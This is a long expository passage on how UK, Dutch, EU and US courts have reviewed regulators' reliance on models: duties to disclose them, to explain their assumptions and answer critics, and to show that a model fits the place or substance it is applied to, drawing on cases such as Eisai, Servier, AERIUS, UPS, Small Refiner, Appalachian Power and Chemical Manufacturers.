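### A professor's secret equations

Another drug company, Servier, brought a case that tested the *Eisai* ruling on a model containing genuinely confidential information. NICE had recommended Servier's osteoporosis drug, strontium ranelate, only for a limited group of women. NICE relied on a model from Sheffield University, which used equations to predict a woman's risk of a fracture from her age, bone density, smoking and other factors. The equations belonged to Professor John Kanis, who had supplied them on a written promise that they would be kept confidential. Even a read-only copy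 of the model would have revealed them, because a user could have worked backwards from the results. The members of NICE's own appraisal committee had not seen the model.

In *Servier Laboratories Ltd v National Institute for Health & Clinical Excellence* (2009), Mr Justice Holman in the High Court refused to read *Eisai* as an absolute rule. NICE sometimes needs unpublished data, and researchers would stop supplying it if NICE broke its promises of secrecy. He held that NICE should normally disclose the working model and its data, and should promise secrecy only if the material is important enough and NICE has tried hard to get permission to disclose it. Even after promising secrecy, NICE must take all reasonable steps to get the owner's consent to disclosure.

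NICE lost because it had not taken those steps. In February 2008 Kanis offered in principle to make his equations available and proposed meeting NICE's chief executive to discuss terms. A NICE official suggested in an internal email that they could simply repeat the request and would then formally have done "our duty". The chief executive never met Kanis. He sent a letter that went astray, waited almost eight weeks before sending it again, and then asked Kanis to confirm a consent that Kanis hadn't given. Holman thought NICE should have arranged the meeting and proposed terms, such as undertakings of secrecy from named people at each organisation. Kanis told the court he would accept such an arrangement.

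Servier's other complaint was about how NICE had dealt with its trial data. Holman dismissed it, but the Court of Appeal upheld it in 2010 because NICE had not adequately explained why it rejected the data.

Eisai has since tried to extend both rulings from models to a single cost figure. In 2025 it appealed within NICE against draft guidance on lecanemab, a newer Alzheimer's drug. NICE's committee had used an estimate by NHS England, which runs the health service, of the cost of giving the drug by infusion. Eisai received the document with the estimate four days before the committee met and considered it incomplete. NICE first responded that NHS England, not NICE, was responsible for any lack of transparency. In a letter that July, Eisai (2025) replied that the committee had chosen to rely on a figure nobody could test, and asked what NICE had done to get the details released. After the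 committee met, NHS England released more of the details in answer to a freedom-of-information request.

*Servier* supports Eisai's second point better than the first. Holman made NICE responsible for seeking the release of someone else's data, but he also accepted that NICE may sometimes rely on data that stays secret.

### Nitrogen permits in the Netherlands

In the Netherlands, anyone could run the disputed software, AERIUS, on a public website. It calculates how much nitrogen a farm, road or factory will deposit on protected nature. Too much nitrogen damages habitats such as peat bogs, and 118 of the country's 162 protected Natura 2000 areas had more than their sensitive habitats could tolerate. Permits had stalled because every project needed a complicated assessment. In July 2015 the government introduced a programme that assessed the nitrogen from all projects together. It forecast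 how far deposits would fall through cleaner farming and other measures, and let new projects add nitrogen equal to part of the expected fall.

AERIUS did three jobs in this programme. One module calculated a project's deposits, a second kept account of how much of the available room permits had used up, and a third forecast the fall in deposits. A project's result largely decided its legal treatment:

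| Nitrogen deposited per hectare per year | What the project needed |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.05 mol (0.7 grams) | Neither a permit nor a notification |
| 0.05 to 1 mol (up to 14 grams) | Usually a notification |
| More than 1 mol | A permit, with a share of the available room |

A conservation group, Werkgroep Behoud de Peel, challenged permits for six livestock farms near two peat bogs in North Brabant. One permit was for a new farm with 300 dairy cows and 320 pigs, which would add as much as 2.99 mol per hectare to one of the bogs. The group complained that outsiders could hardly see the assumptions, forecasts and calculations behind the programme. The Council of State, the country's highest general administrative court, ruled on the case on 17 May 2017 (Raad van State's *Uitspraak 201600614/1/R2* (2017)).

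The software came with 190 factsheets, but the court still found important gaps. *Geautomatiseerde besluitvorming in het omgevingsrecht* (Benhadi, 2019) lists ten of them. The ministers had not explained how their forecast took into account that ammonia in the air had not fallen for some time. They had not shown where they got the percentage of farms expected to close. The calculations behind the 0.05 mol threshold were missing.

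To people affected by a permit, the court reasoned, a partly automated decision can be a "black box", because they can't check what it rests on. They then go to court on unequal terms with the government, and the judges cannot properly review the permit either. To prevent this, the ministers had to publish their choices, data and assumptions

- fully;
- in time;
- on their own initiative; and
- in a suitable form, so that third parties could get at them.

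The material had to be good enough for people to assess the choices, or have an expert assess them, and to dispute them with reasons.

Benhadi traces this duty to two earlier cases about noise. In a 2015 case about Groningen's ring road, the minister had left the noise model's coordinates out of the report and argued that an expert could have made an appointment to see them. The court held that he should have attached the data without being asked. If there was too much to attach, he should have put it online and said so in the report. If that was impossible, the report should have said where people could inspect it.

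RIVM, the public health institute that manages AERIUS, found that the software's method was correct. The court objected that outsiders could not confirm this, and it told the ministers to fill the gaps. It also asked the EU Court of Justice whether the programme complied with European habitats law. In 2019, after the EU court had answered, the Council of State ruled that the programme could not justify permits because it relied on uncertain future benefits. AERIUS remained in use, and opponents disputed its calculations again in the later ViA15 motorway case.

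### UPS and the model that changed

The European Commission can block a merger that would seriously harm competition, and in January 2013 it stopped the American parcel company UPS from buying its Dutch rival TNT. The Commission had used an econometric model to estimate from past data how prices vary with the amount of competition, and then to predict how much the merger would raise them. It discussed earlier versions of the model with UPS but did not show the company the final version, which it had settled on in November 2012, more than two months before its decision.

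The EU's General Court cancelled the decision in 2017 because the changes to the model were not negligible. The final version used one kind of variable to estimate the effect of competition on prices and another to predict the effect of the merger. In *Commission v United Parcel Service* (2019), the Court of Justice agreed, holding that companies must be able to comment on everything the Commission intends to rely on, including its econometric models and the choices of method behind them. The Commission argued that merger control has tight deadlines, but the court held that the Commission had to reconcile speed with the right to a defence.

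UPS only had to show that it might have had even a slight chance of defending itself better, not that the Commission would have decided differently. That is arguably easier to show than the "credible challenge" American courts ask for.

UPS won too late to buy TNT, which FedEx had acquired in 2016. UPS claimed about €1.7 billion in damages, but the General Court rejected the claim in 2022 because UPS had not shown that the Commission's failure to disclose the model caused its loss.

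### Bank levies and other banks' secrets

The Single Resolution Board, the EU agency that deals with failing banks, collects a yearly levy for a rescue fund. It first sets the total and then divides it among the banks according to their size and risk. Suppose, in a simplified version, that three banks must raise €100 million between them:

| | Size | Risk multiplier | Size × multiplier | Levy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
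| Bank A | 50 | 0.8 | 40 | €40 million |
| Bank B | 30 | 1.0 | 30 | €30 million |
| Bank C | 20 | 1.5 | 30 | €30 million |

If A's multiplier rises to 1.5, its weighted size becomes 75 and the total becomes 135. B's levy then falls to about €22 million, although nothing about B has changed. Each bank's risk multiplier also depends on the other banks, because the Board ranks banks on each measure of risk and sorts them into groups called bins. A bank would therefore need confidential data about all the others to check its own bill completely.

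Landesbank Baden-Württemberg, a German public bank, challenged its levy for 2017. In 2020 the General Court cancelled the levy, partly because the bank could not verify the calculation. It also held that some of the rules for the levy were unlawful because they made a full explanation impossible. The Board and the Commission appealed, and in 2021 the Court of Justice rejected this reasoning. It held that if every bank had to be able to verify its levy, the EU could never base a levy on a comparison of confidential data, so the duty to give reasons has to be balanced against business secrets.

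The Board still lost, because the Court of Justice held that it could have disclosed more without revealing any bank's confidential data, for example by publishing the boundary values of each bin in anonymous form. A bank could then compare its own figures with the boundaries to check that the Board had put it in the right bin, though it would still have to trust the Board for the totals. The court cancelled the decision as it applied to the German bank but kept it in effect for up to six months so that the Board could replace it.

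### What each authority had to hand over

| Case | What | To whom | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Eisai* | A working copy of the model | The organisations NICE consulted | While they could still influence the guidance |
| *Servier* | The working copy and its data, if the owner consents after a proper request | The same organisations, under a promise of secrecy | During the appraisal |
| AERIUS | Choices, data and assumptions | Anyone, without a request | In time to contest a permit |
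| UPS | The final model and the choices of method behind it | The companies that want to merge | Before the decision |
| Landesbank Baden-Württemberg | The method and anonymous data about the other banks | Each bank that pays | With the decision |

An authority could satisfy one of these courts and fail in another. NICE explained its assumptions at length but wouldn't let anyone change them. The Dutch ministers let anyone run AERIUS but did not explain the forecasts behind it. A critic needs an explanation to identify doubtful assumptions and a working copy to see how much they affect the result.

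The recipients differ because the duties have different sources. UPS and the German bank relied on rights held by the company that a decision affects, so a competitor or customer could not have used them in the same way. Under *Eisai*, the duty is owed to those whom the authority consults. The Dutch duty is the widest, since even a neighbour who learns of a farm's permit after the province grants it can use what the ministers published.

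## Explaining assumptions and answering critics

Critics who can see how a model works can say which of its assumptions they think are wrong. US courts then expect the agency to defend those assumptions with reasons and evidence. Judges have repeatedly taken their wording of this duty from *Small Refiner Lead Phase-down Task Force v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1983), a D.C. Circuit case about lead in gasoline.

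### Many refineries treated as one

Adding lead was a cheap way to make high-octane gasoline, but the exhaust poisoned people, especially small children. On 29 October 1982 EPA limited all refiners to 1.10 grams of lead per gallon of leaded gasoline. It had proposed a looser limit of 2.50 grams for small refiners, but instead gave them until July 1983 to get down to 1.10 grams, with an interim limit of 1.90 grams from 1 November 1982.

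A refinery that uses less lead in its gasoline needs equipment to raise the octane another way, and some small refineries lacked it. EPA's contractor estimated their costs with a model that treated all small refineries as a single refinery with average equipment and costs. This amounted to assuming that a badly equipped refinery could get what it lacked from a better one at no extra cost. In practice, it would have to buy high-octane ingredients or "lead credits" from a refinery that had used less lead than the limit allowed. The contractor acknowledged that the model therefore understated the cost.

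Judge Wald applied the rule from her opinion in *Sierra Club v. Costle* that an agency must explain its model and, if someone challenges the method, provide a "complete analytic defense". The agency may choose a simple model over an elaborate and expensive one, and a court will reverse only if the simplification makes the agency's conclusions unreasonable.

Wald refused to hear the small refiners' technical objections because they had not criticised the model during the comment period. But the whole estimate depended on treating the small refiners as one refinery, and she held that EPA must justify an assumption that important even if nobody objects to it.

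EPA managed this for the final limit. Refiners already bought and sold high-octane ingredients, and 17 small refineries probably couldn't have made saleable gasoline without them. Lead credits were new, but the industry was competitive, and the government's experience with similar schemes suggested that refiners would trade them.

The interim limit depended on the same trading, and refiners had only two days to prepare for it. EPA had no evidence that a market in credits would "spring up overnight". EPA also claimed that small refiners already averaged 2.17 grams, but that figure included companies that only blend ingredients made elsewhere. The refineries that processed crude oil averaged 2.36 grams, by EPA's own data. The court cancelled the interim limit for these reasons and because EPA had given no notice of it. Wald wrote that the judges would have been reluctant to second-guess an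 estimate of how long the market would take to develop, but EPA had apparently never considered the question.

EPA's lawyers also argued that the agency needed to show only that lead in gasoline is harmful and that the rule would reduce it. Wald rejected this because the same argument would support any limit. An agency must say why it chose its number, although it doesn't have to prove that 1.10 is better than a slightly higher or lower figure. She found EPA's health evidence "sloppy" on this point, since the agency had never estimated how much lead would remain in people's blood under other limits. The court upheld the limit because EPA had also weighed the health benefits against the industry's costs.

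### Growth forecasts for power stations

The duty to explain decided a much larger case in 2001. Power stations give off nitrogen oxides, which help to form ozone, and the pollution drifts into other states. EPA issued two rules to reduce it. One told 22 states and the District of Columbia to cut their emissions, and the other applied directly to plants in 12 of those states and the District. Under both rules, EPA calculated how much the power stations in each state could emit between May and September:

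emissions budget = fuel use in 1995 or 1996 × growth to 2007 × 0.15 pounds per million Btu

EPA measured fuel use by heat content, in British thermal units (Btu), and used the higher of the two years' figures. For West Virginia it forecast 3 per cent growth, to about 358 trillion Btu in 2007, which gave the state a budget of about 26,900 tons. If the forecast was too low, the state's power stations would have to cut their emissions further or buy allowances from plants elsewhere.

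The growth figures came from the Integrated Planning Model, a simulation of the electricity industry. EPA took the average yearly growth that the model predicted for 2001 to 2010 and applied it to 1996 to 2007. But EPA also had the model's figures for 1996 to 2001 and for 2007, and used them to estimate what the rules would cost. The same rule therefore contained two different sets of growth rates.

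In May, the D.C. Circuit (2001) reviewed the second rule in the first of two decisions called *Appalachian Power*, and accepted the model but not the growth figures. Power companies had pointed out that plants in Michigan and West Virginia used more fuel in 1998 than EPA forecast for 2007. The court said that a model's assumptions must have a "rational relationship" to the real world, and it found none of EPA's replies adequate.

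| EPA's reply | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|
| Companies can buy more allowances. | They would have to pay for them. |
| Fuel use varies from year to year. | That does not explain why use in 2007 would be well below use in 1998. |
| The differences probably even out across the region. | EPA set the budgets state by state. |
| The forecasts may be too high for some plants. | An inaccurate forecast is not reasonable just because some companies benefit from it. |

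McGarity and Wagner similarly concluded from the lawsuits they studied that courts usually favor real-world evidence over a model when the two conflict. But the judges did not say that EPA's forecast was wrong. In June 2001, in *Appalachian Power Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, the D.C. Circuit also sent back the growth figures in the first rule. The judges wrote that EPA's choice of years might well have been reasonable, but they could not tell because the agency had never explained it.

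### Which comments need an answer

An agency does not have to answer every comment in detail, but the D.C. Circuit said in its May decision that it would overturn a rule if EPA failed to respond to specific challenges that were central enough to the agency's decision. EPA faced several other objections in the same case and won on most of them.

North Carolina and other states told EPA that they expected faster growth than the model predicted. Instead of addressing each forecast, EPA replied that all states needed the same method, that the model had been through years of public criticism, and that it accounted for the main influences on electricity generation. The court accepted this general answer, though it added that the states' forecasts might be better than EPA's. EPA could answer a rival forecast by defending its method because the rival forecast was only another prediction. But the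 amount of fuel that plants had already burned was a fact, so EPA had to explain why its forecast was still reasonable in light of it.

Owners of industrial plants complained that EPA had ignored the effect of their lower smokestacks, which might keep pollution from travelling as far. The court held that this claim was too vague to undermine the model, because the owners never estimated how much difference the lower smokestacks made.

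Another objection failed because it came too late. EPA had hired a modeller, Gary Dorris, whose work, according to North Carolina, showed that the state did not contribute significantly to its neighbours' pollution. North Carolina requested his studies under the Freedom of Information Act, and EPA refused. In August 1999 the state asked EPA to consider the studies anyway, but the agency had settled that part of the rule in May. The court held that EPA could ignore them, even though the agency might have had drafts while the comment period was still open. A critic who is waiting for documents therefore does better to object in time and add the evidence later.

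### The same figures with better reasons

EPA published its answer to the court on 1 May 2002 and did not change any of the growth rates. Its *Response to Court Remand on NOX SIP Call and Section 126 Rule* (2002) gave the missing reasons and added several more years of data. The table shows summer fuel use in five of the disputed states, in trillions of Btu.

| State | EPA's forecast for 2007 | Peak | Actual use in 2001 |
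|---|---|---|---|
| West Virginia | 358 | 392 in 1999 (9.3% above forecast) | 360 (0.6% above) |
| Illinois | 409 | 451 in 1998 (10.2% above) | 434 (6.1% above) |
| Missouri | 309 | 335 in 1999 (8.4% above) | 330 (6.6% above) |
| Michigan | 410 | 408 in 1998 (0.4% below) | 374 (8.7% below) |
| Virginia | 228 | 226 in 1999 (1.0% below) | 214 (6.3% below) |

According to these figures, the court was wrong about Michigan, which in 1998 came very close to its forecast for 2007 but never passed it, and right about West Virginia, which passed its forecast in 1997.

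The court had also assumed that a state using less fuel must be generating less electricity. EPA explained that a state can burn less coal, oil and gas while generating more electricity, if its nuclear plants run more or its boilers become more efficient. It can also import power. In Illinois, five reactors with nearly 14 per cent of the state's generating capacity were out of service in 1997 and 1998. After three of them restarted in 1999, fuel use fell, although people in Illinois bought more electricity.

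EPA then had to show that fuel use could fall over a period as long as nine or ten years. It went back to 1960 and found such falls in most states. West Virginia's fuel use, for example, dropped 5.5 per cent between 1981 and 1991. But according to a footnote, it fell in only two of the 31 ten-year periods that EPA examined. The evidence therefore showed that a long decline was possible but gave little reason to expect one.

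EPA's comparison with other methods was more useful. EPA counted how many states (and the District of Columbia) had already used more fuel in some recent year than each method forecast for 2007. The total was seven under EPA's method, ten under growth rates from a working group of states and industry, and nine if every state had the same growth rate. Using the model's own figures for 2007 also gave seven, but the results for particular states were very different. West Virginia's growth, for example, would have been 35 per cent instead of 3. EPA said it preferred its own method because the model was better at predicting the change between two years than the exact level in either one.

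EPA also had practical reasons for choosing 2001–2010. Most of that period fell within the years it needed, and adding earlier years would have meant simplifying other parts of the model to keep it manageable. EPA also wanted to use the same results in other programmes.

EPA won in the D.C. Circuit's *State of West Virginia v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2004). The court accepted EPA's practical reasons and the evidence of past declines. It could consider them because EPA had given them in a new published decision, as the Securities and Exchange Commission had done before it won the second *Chenery* case. But the judges also relied on the gap between forecast and reality being "no longer so severe", which was partly luck. If West Virginia had gone on burning more fuel after 1999, EPA would have had the same reasons for its method but a much harder case.

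The D.C. Circuit did find one mistake. EPA had invited comments on its first batch of new data but not on a second batch, released in March 2002. The Clean Air Act lets a court overturn a rule for such an error only if there is a substantial likelihood that the rule would otherwise have changed significantly. The states said they would have sent evidence about nuclear power in Illinois, but Illinois had already sent it in response to the first batch.

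EPA had lowered other bodies' forecasts of electricity demand because it expected energy-saving programmes to work well. The challengers also objected to this, and to how EPA had divided the model's regional results among the states. The court refused to consider either objection because nobody had raised it in the original rulemaking or the first lawsuits.

This is hard to reconcile with *Small Refiner*, which required EPA to justify a vital assumption whether or not anyone objected. The 2004 opinion itself describes electricity demand as one of the model's most critical assumptions. Perhaps the cases differ because these challengers had already been to court once and were trying to widen the dispute the second time. Critics can't safely rely on the *Small Refiner* exception, so they should object to every important assumption when the agency first asks for comments.

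### Boilers assigned at random

The Department of Energy got a similar second chance with a boiler rule, but lost. In January 2020 it set stricter efficiency standards for the large boilers that heat commercial and apartment buildings. The D.C. Circuit (2022) explained that the law let the Department go beyond the standards of the heating engineers' professional society only if "clear and convincing evidence" showed that stricter standards were feasible and economically justified and would save significant energy. The Department's assumptions therefore had to support a stronger conclusion than EPA's growth forecasts did.

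The Department estimated the savings with a simulation of 10,000 cases. In each case, it compared the lifetime cost of a boiler that met the new standard with that of the boiler the building would have had without the rule. It had to decide which buildings would have bought efficient boilers anyway, and it chose those buildings at random.

According to ELR's *American Public Gas Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2022), gas suppliers and boiler manufacturers argued that buyers don't choose boilers at random, and that the Department had therefore inflated the value of its standard. An efficient boiler costs more to buy but less to run, so it makes most sense for a building that needs a lot of heat. If the owners of such buildings already buy efficient boilers, their savings don't result from the standard.

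An invented example shows how much can depend on this assumption. Suppose that 50 hospitals and 50 village halls each need a boiler. An efficient one costs $10,000 extra and uses a tenth less fuel for 20 years. A hospital spends $20,000 a year on gas, so it saves $40,000, a net gain of $30,000. A hall spends $2,000 a year, so it saves $4,000, a net loss of $6,000. Half of the 100 buildings would buy an efficient boiler without any rule, and the rule forces the other half to buy one.

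| | Boilers assigned at random | Owners choose the cheaper option |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals that the rule affects | 25 | 0 |
| Halls that the rule affects | 25 | 50 |
| Hospitals' gain | $750,000 | $0 |
| Halls' loss | $150,000 | $300,000 |
| Overall result | $600,000 gain | $300,000 loss |

Both columns have the same buildings, boilers and number of efficient boilers sold. They differ only in the assumption about who buys the efficient boilers, and changing that assumption turns a gain into a loss.

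In January 2022 the court sent the rule back. Justia's *American Public Gas Association v. Department of Energy* (2022) reports that the Department had given no "cogent and reasoned response" to criticism of how it assigned boilers, a step crucial to its case. The court also wanted better answers on two other inputs, the price of gas and the number of hours a boiler runs. Large buyers may pay less than the average price for gas. Running hours matter because an efficient boiler saves more fuel the longer it runs, and the Department worked them out by assuming a heating load of 30 Btu an hour for every square foot.

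The rule stayed in force in the meantime. The Department published a supplement with its answers that April, and in June the court refused a request to cancel the rule, according to the Climate Litigation Database's *American Public Gas Association v. U.S. Department of Energy*. The challengers sued again. In July 2023 the court cancelled both the original rule and the supplement, according to ELR's *American Public Gas Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2023).

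*Energy Department's Second Boiler Rule Vacated by D.C. Circuit* (Hawkins, 2023) reports that the second explanation failed because the Department could not justify issuing its supplement without notice and comment. The Department had also failed to address the effect of assuming 30 Btu an hour. Having found these faults, the judges did not decide whether random assignment was sound.

EPA made the same procedural mistake on a smaller scale in 2002, when it did not ask for comments on its second batch of data. But it had asked for comments on the first batch and received 34, and the Clean Air Act made its error easier to excuse. An agency that needs new reasons to save a rule takes a serious risk if it doesn't let critics respond to them.

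### Furnaces and water heaters

The dispute over random assignment continued in a challenge to the Department's standards for household furnaces and commercial water heaters. These standards favour condensing appliances, which capture extra heat by cooling the exhaust until its water vapour turns to liquid. Trade groups, manufacturers and energy suppliers argued that the rules would drive non-condensing models off the market, even though these had features some customers needed, and that the Department had not justified the rules economically.

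The argument about random assignment had by now become more refined. Buyers do not always choose what is cheapest in the long run. A landlord who buys a furnace, for instance, may care little about gas bills that the tenant pays. The challengers replied that the Department had not shown that random assignment reasonably represented such failures. This is a fair point, because buyers can make many mistakes and still tend to put efficient equipment where it saves the most. The true result in the earlier example would then lie between the two columns.

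On 4 November 2025 the D.C. Circuit rejected the challenge two to one, according to ELR's *American Gas Ass'n v. United States Department of Energy* (2025). The Supreme Court vacated that decision in June 2026. Law360's *High Court Reopens Review Of DOE Furnace Efficiency Rules* reports that the justices told the D.C. Circuit to reconsider the case because the Trump administration intended to revise the rules. The justices left the standards in place and did not decide whether the Department may assign appliances at random. If the Department replaces the standards before the D.C. Circuit rules again, that court may not have to decide the question in this case.

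## Whether the model fits the place, substance or period it is used for

An agency can explain every assumption in a model and still lose because it used the model in the wrong place. The smokestack equation, for example, rests on the assumption that the ground is flat. That is a useful simplification on a plain with a few low rises. But the equation may badly understate the pollution at the school if the school stands on a hillside level with the top of the stack, because the wind can blow the centre of the plume straight at the school.

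Judges accept that every model leaves things out. Ginsburg (1994), in *Chemical Manufacturers Association v. Environmental Protection Agency*, wrote for the D.C. Circuit that "a model is meant to simplify reality in order to make it tractable". A court should normally judge a model by how useful its results are, not by how accurate its assumptions are. To illustrate the limit of this principle, he wrote that someone who knows that a type of fish comes from the sea can reasonably predict that it will die in fresh water. But if this particular fish is found to come from a lake, it would be foolish to keep insisting that it needs salt.

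An agency's use of a model is arbitrary if the model "bears no rational relationship to the reality it purports to represent". Randolph (1998), in *Columbia Falls Aluminum Company v. Environmental Protection Agency*, took this test from the D.C. Circuit's *American Iron and Steel Institute v. Environmental Protection Agency* (1997), a case about water-quality rules for the Great Lakes. Most of those rules survived. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's *American Iron & Steel Inst. v. EPA* (1997), the court cancelled the criteria for polychlorinated biphenyls, a group of toxic industrial chemicals, and two other provisions. It rejected the other challenges or found them premature.

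Under this test an agency needs some evidence connecting its model to the place, substance or period it is used for, but it doesn't have to prove that the model is accurate. The disputes are about how much evidence is enough.

### Ohio's power stations

In 1976 Ohio was the only major industrial state without an enforceable plan for sulphur dioxide. It had twice withdrawn its own, so EPA imposed one. EPA's first draft used a "rollback" model, under which every source in a region had to cut its emissions, whether or not it contributed to the problem. Industry's consultants asked for a more precise model. EPA responded with RAM, which estimated how much each smokestack added to the pollution at a given spot from the plant's capacity, the sulphur in its fuel, the height of the stack, the terrain and the weather.

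Under the national standard, an area's 24-hour average could exceed 365 micrograms per cubic metre only once a year, so compliance depended on the area's second-worst day. EPA ran RAM for every day of the year, assuming that each plant operated at full capacity around the clock, and based the limits on the second-worst result.

Thirty-two companies challenged the plan, but the Sixth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Ohio, upheld the use of RAM in *Cleveland Electric Illuminating Company v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Edwards, 1978). The court admitted that the record contained no "positive proofs" of RAM's accuracy. Testing it thoroughly would have taken years and far more monitors than anyone had, and Ohio had more than 1,000 sources. The companies preferred a model built by the consultants Enviroplan, who had refused to show EPA how it worked. If RAM did predict too much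 pollution, the error would at least protect people's health.

The court's best evidence came from six sites in Dayton, where EPA had both a prediction and some measurements. The figures are for the second-worst day of the year, in micrograms per cubic metre.

| Site | RAM's prediction | Highest yearly figure, 1972–76 | Years above the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 195 | 219 | 1 of 1 |
| 2 | 201 | 438 | 1 of 5 |
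| 3 | 83 | 117 | 1 of 3 |
| 4 | 109 | 151 | 1 of 3 |
| 5 | 161 | 198 | 1 of 4 |
| 6 | 207 | 110 | 0 of 4 |

Measured pollution had exceeded RAM's prediction at five of the six sites in the Dayton comparison, although the companies said the model overpredicted. Most of the yearly figures were below the predictions, as one would expect if plants seldom run at full capacity. The comparison was still a weak test of a model used for a whole state. Enviroplan had compared predictions with measurements around Akron, Toledo and Canton and found gross overprediction, which EPA attributed mostly to errors in the data it had fed into the model. EPA's lawyers had made the Dayton comparison after the record closed. The court allowed this because the raw numbers were already in the record, but its ruling is hard to reconcile with the *Chenery* rule against reasons an agency gives only after its decision.

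### Gusty winds and hills

EPA used a different model, MAXT-24, for isolated rural plants. It worked much like RAM but treated each plant separately and added a general background level of pollution. *Cincinnati Gas & Electric Co. v. Environmental Protection Agency* (Edwards, 1978) upheld this model too, except for one assumption about the weather.

MAXT-24 sorted the weather into six classes, each with its own values for how fast a plume spreads. In Class A, the gustiest, the plume reaches the ground before it thins out, so the model predicts high concentrations at ground level. According to the power companies, Class A had determined the limits for almost a third of the state's power plants. They argued that the downdraughts in this weather don't last as long as the model assumed and that the gusts also scatter the plume sideways. EPA replied that nobody had produced better data than its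 own, which came from a 1950s study in Nebraska. But in February 1977 a conference of specialists, held at EPA's request, had recommended replacing the Class A values with those for Class B. The court found EPA's position arbitrary because the agency had ignored that advice, and told it to reconsider.

EPA reconsidered and kept the Class A assumption, this time citing studies from the Karlsruhe Nuclear Research Center in Germany. The companies objected that the German data did not apply to their plants and that EPA had misread them. In *Ohio Power Co. v. United States Environmental Protection Agency*, Edwards (1984) declined to decide who was right about the science and upheld the assumption because EPA had supported it.

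The companies had also objected to how MAXT-24 treated hills. The model originally assumed that the plume travelled downwind in a straight line and hit any hill in its path with full force. Shell argued that the wind carries a plume up and over hills. EPA had compared the model's predictions with monitor readings and found that the model did well on flat ground but consistently predicted too much pollution on hilly ground. It corrected this by treating every hill as no taller than the stack. EPA had not validated the corrected version, that is, tested its results against independent observations. The court accepted the correction anyway, because nothing in the record showed that it was wrong.

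Courts don't automatically reject a model when measurements contradict it, either. Cincinnati Gas & Electric had two monitors where it expected the most pollution from one of its plants, and for three years they showed that the air met the standard. EPA instead relied on the MAXT-24 model and classified the township as failing, although its own guidance was to prefer "adequate monitoring data" where the two conflicted. Phillips (1980), in *Cincinnati Gas & Electric Co. v. Costle*, held that the company had merely asserted that two monitors were adequate.

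The court ruled on EPA's use of models in two more Ohio counties the same year, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *Columbus & S. Ohio Elec. Co. v. Costle* (1980). The court let EPA prefer its model to a company's monitors in Pickaway County. EPA lost in Coshocton County because it had relied on a model that the court had already held partly invalid.

### Two plants on Lake Erie

A court can uphold limits based on a model that is wrong for some of the places where it is used. The limits upheld in *Cleveland Electric* covered two plants on the shore of Lake Erie, Eastlake and Avon Lake. In the same year, their owner gave EPA studies comparing RAM's predictions with measurements near the plants. The predictions were much too high, and EPA agreed that RAM was the wrong model for these two sites.

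EPA first proposed letting the plants emit as much as they already did. When critics objected, it ran CRSTER, another model closely related to MAXT-24, and set new limits in June 1980.

| Plant | Limit based on RAM (pounds of sulphur dioxide per million Btu) | Limit based on CRSTER |
|---|---|---|
| Eastlake | 1.43 | 5.65 |
| Avon Lake | 1.15 | 4.10 or 4.65, depending on the oil |

The challengers now included Massachusetts, New York and other eastern states, which thought the limits were too loose. *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (Merritt, 1986) held that EPA had acted arbitrarily by using CRSTER at these plants without testing it there.

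EPA had tested CRSTER at four other power stations, three in southern Ohio and one on Cape Cod Bay in Massachusetts. Its manual described the model as "generally accurate within a factor of 2", so a prediction of 200 micrograms could mean anything from 100 to 400, when the national limit was 365. CRSTER also consistently predicted too little pollution for the second-worst day, the figure used to determine compliance. Its errors varied from plant to plant, which suggested that local conditions mattered. Everyone agreed that the lake affected how the smoke spread, but nothing in the record showed how. Merritt did not discuss whether the results from Cape Cod Bay, another shoreline, helped to answer that question.

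EPA's own 1978 guideline encouraged checking models against measured data. The owner's study of RAM had already shown that such a check was possible at these plants, although collecting the data would take at least a year. The court asked the parties to propose a programme of tests and temporary limits. Judge Albert Engel agreed to that order but wanted to see the answers before deciding whether EPA had been arbitrary.

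EPA and some of the companies asked the court to reconsider. In its second opinion in *State of Ohio v. United States Environmental Protection Agency* (1986), the Sixth Circuit stood by its decision but said EPA did not have to validate every model at every place where it uses one. The court stressed that EPA had changed its position and now allowed "400% more" sulphur dioxide. The increase was actually about 300 per cent, to four times the old limits, but this error does not weaken the court's point. The court dropped its plan to supervise the tests and sent the matter back to EPA, as both EPA and the states' side had asked.

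The Sixth Circuit had accepted much weaker evidence in 1978, when it was reviewing limits for a whole state. In 1986 it was reviewing only two plants, so it could realistically demand that the model be tested there. The likely consequences of an error were also different. If RAM, the 1978 model, was wrong, companies probably spent too much on cleaner fuel, whereas if CRSTER, the 1986 model, was wrong, people near the plants breathed more sulphur dioxide than the law allowed.

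### A solid modelled as a gas

In *Chemical Manufacturers*, EPA applied one calculation to 189 hazardous air pollutants. Congress had let factories postpone new pollution controls for six years if they first cut these emissions by 90 per cent. A factory could make up for a smaller cut in one pollutant with a larger cut in another. But if it fell short on a "high risk" pollutant, extra cuts in an ordinary one counted for only a tenth. EPA had to decide which pollutants were high risk. Besides dioxins, furans and known carcinogens, it identified them in this way:

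1. It imagined a plant that releases ten tons of a gas a year, at 20°C, from a single stack 10 metres high, in average weather.
2. A dispersion model gave the concentration nearby, 5.02 micrograms per cubic metre. This figure was the same for every pollutant.
3. EPA divided it by the concentration that it thought a person could breathe for 70 years without harm.
4. If the answer was 10 or more, the pollutant was high risk.

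The safe concentration for methylene diphenyl diisocyanate (MDI), an ingredient of polyurethane foam, was 0.05 micrograms, and dividing 5.02 by that gives about 100. Because the 5.02 was the same for every pollutant, any pollutant with a safe concentration of about 0.5 micrograms or less went on the list, however it behaved in the air.

MDI does not behave like the gas the model assumes. It is solid at both 20°C and 37°C, hardly evaporates, and usually travels as fine particles, which the manufacturers said settle quickly. EPA conceded that MDI is solid at 20°C but replied that factories probably released it at higher temperatures, so it would spread like a gas. EPA responded to the point about particles only by saying that it "still believes" the model was appropriate. Ginsburg accused the agency of a "let them eat cake" attitude and found no rational relationship "between the model and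 the molecule".

EPA had originally planned a "reality check", under which it would list a pollutant only if at least one factory reported emitting more than ten tons of it a year. EPA dropped this check in the final rule because only large factories reported their emissions, so a pollutant that came mainly from small ones might go unlisted. That concern was sensible, but when the manufacturers submitted data to show that no factory emitted ten tons of MDI a year, EPA dismissed the data as irrelevant. Without the check, nothing in the procedure could correct the result for a chemical that the model did not fit. Ginsburg wrote that the more inflexibly an agency applies a model, the more closely a court will examine its reply to specific evidence of a poor fit.

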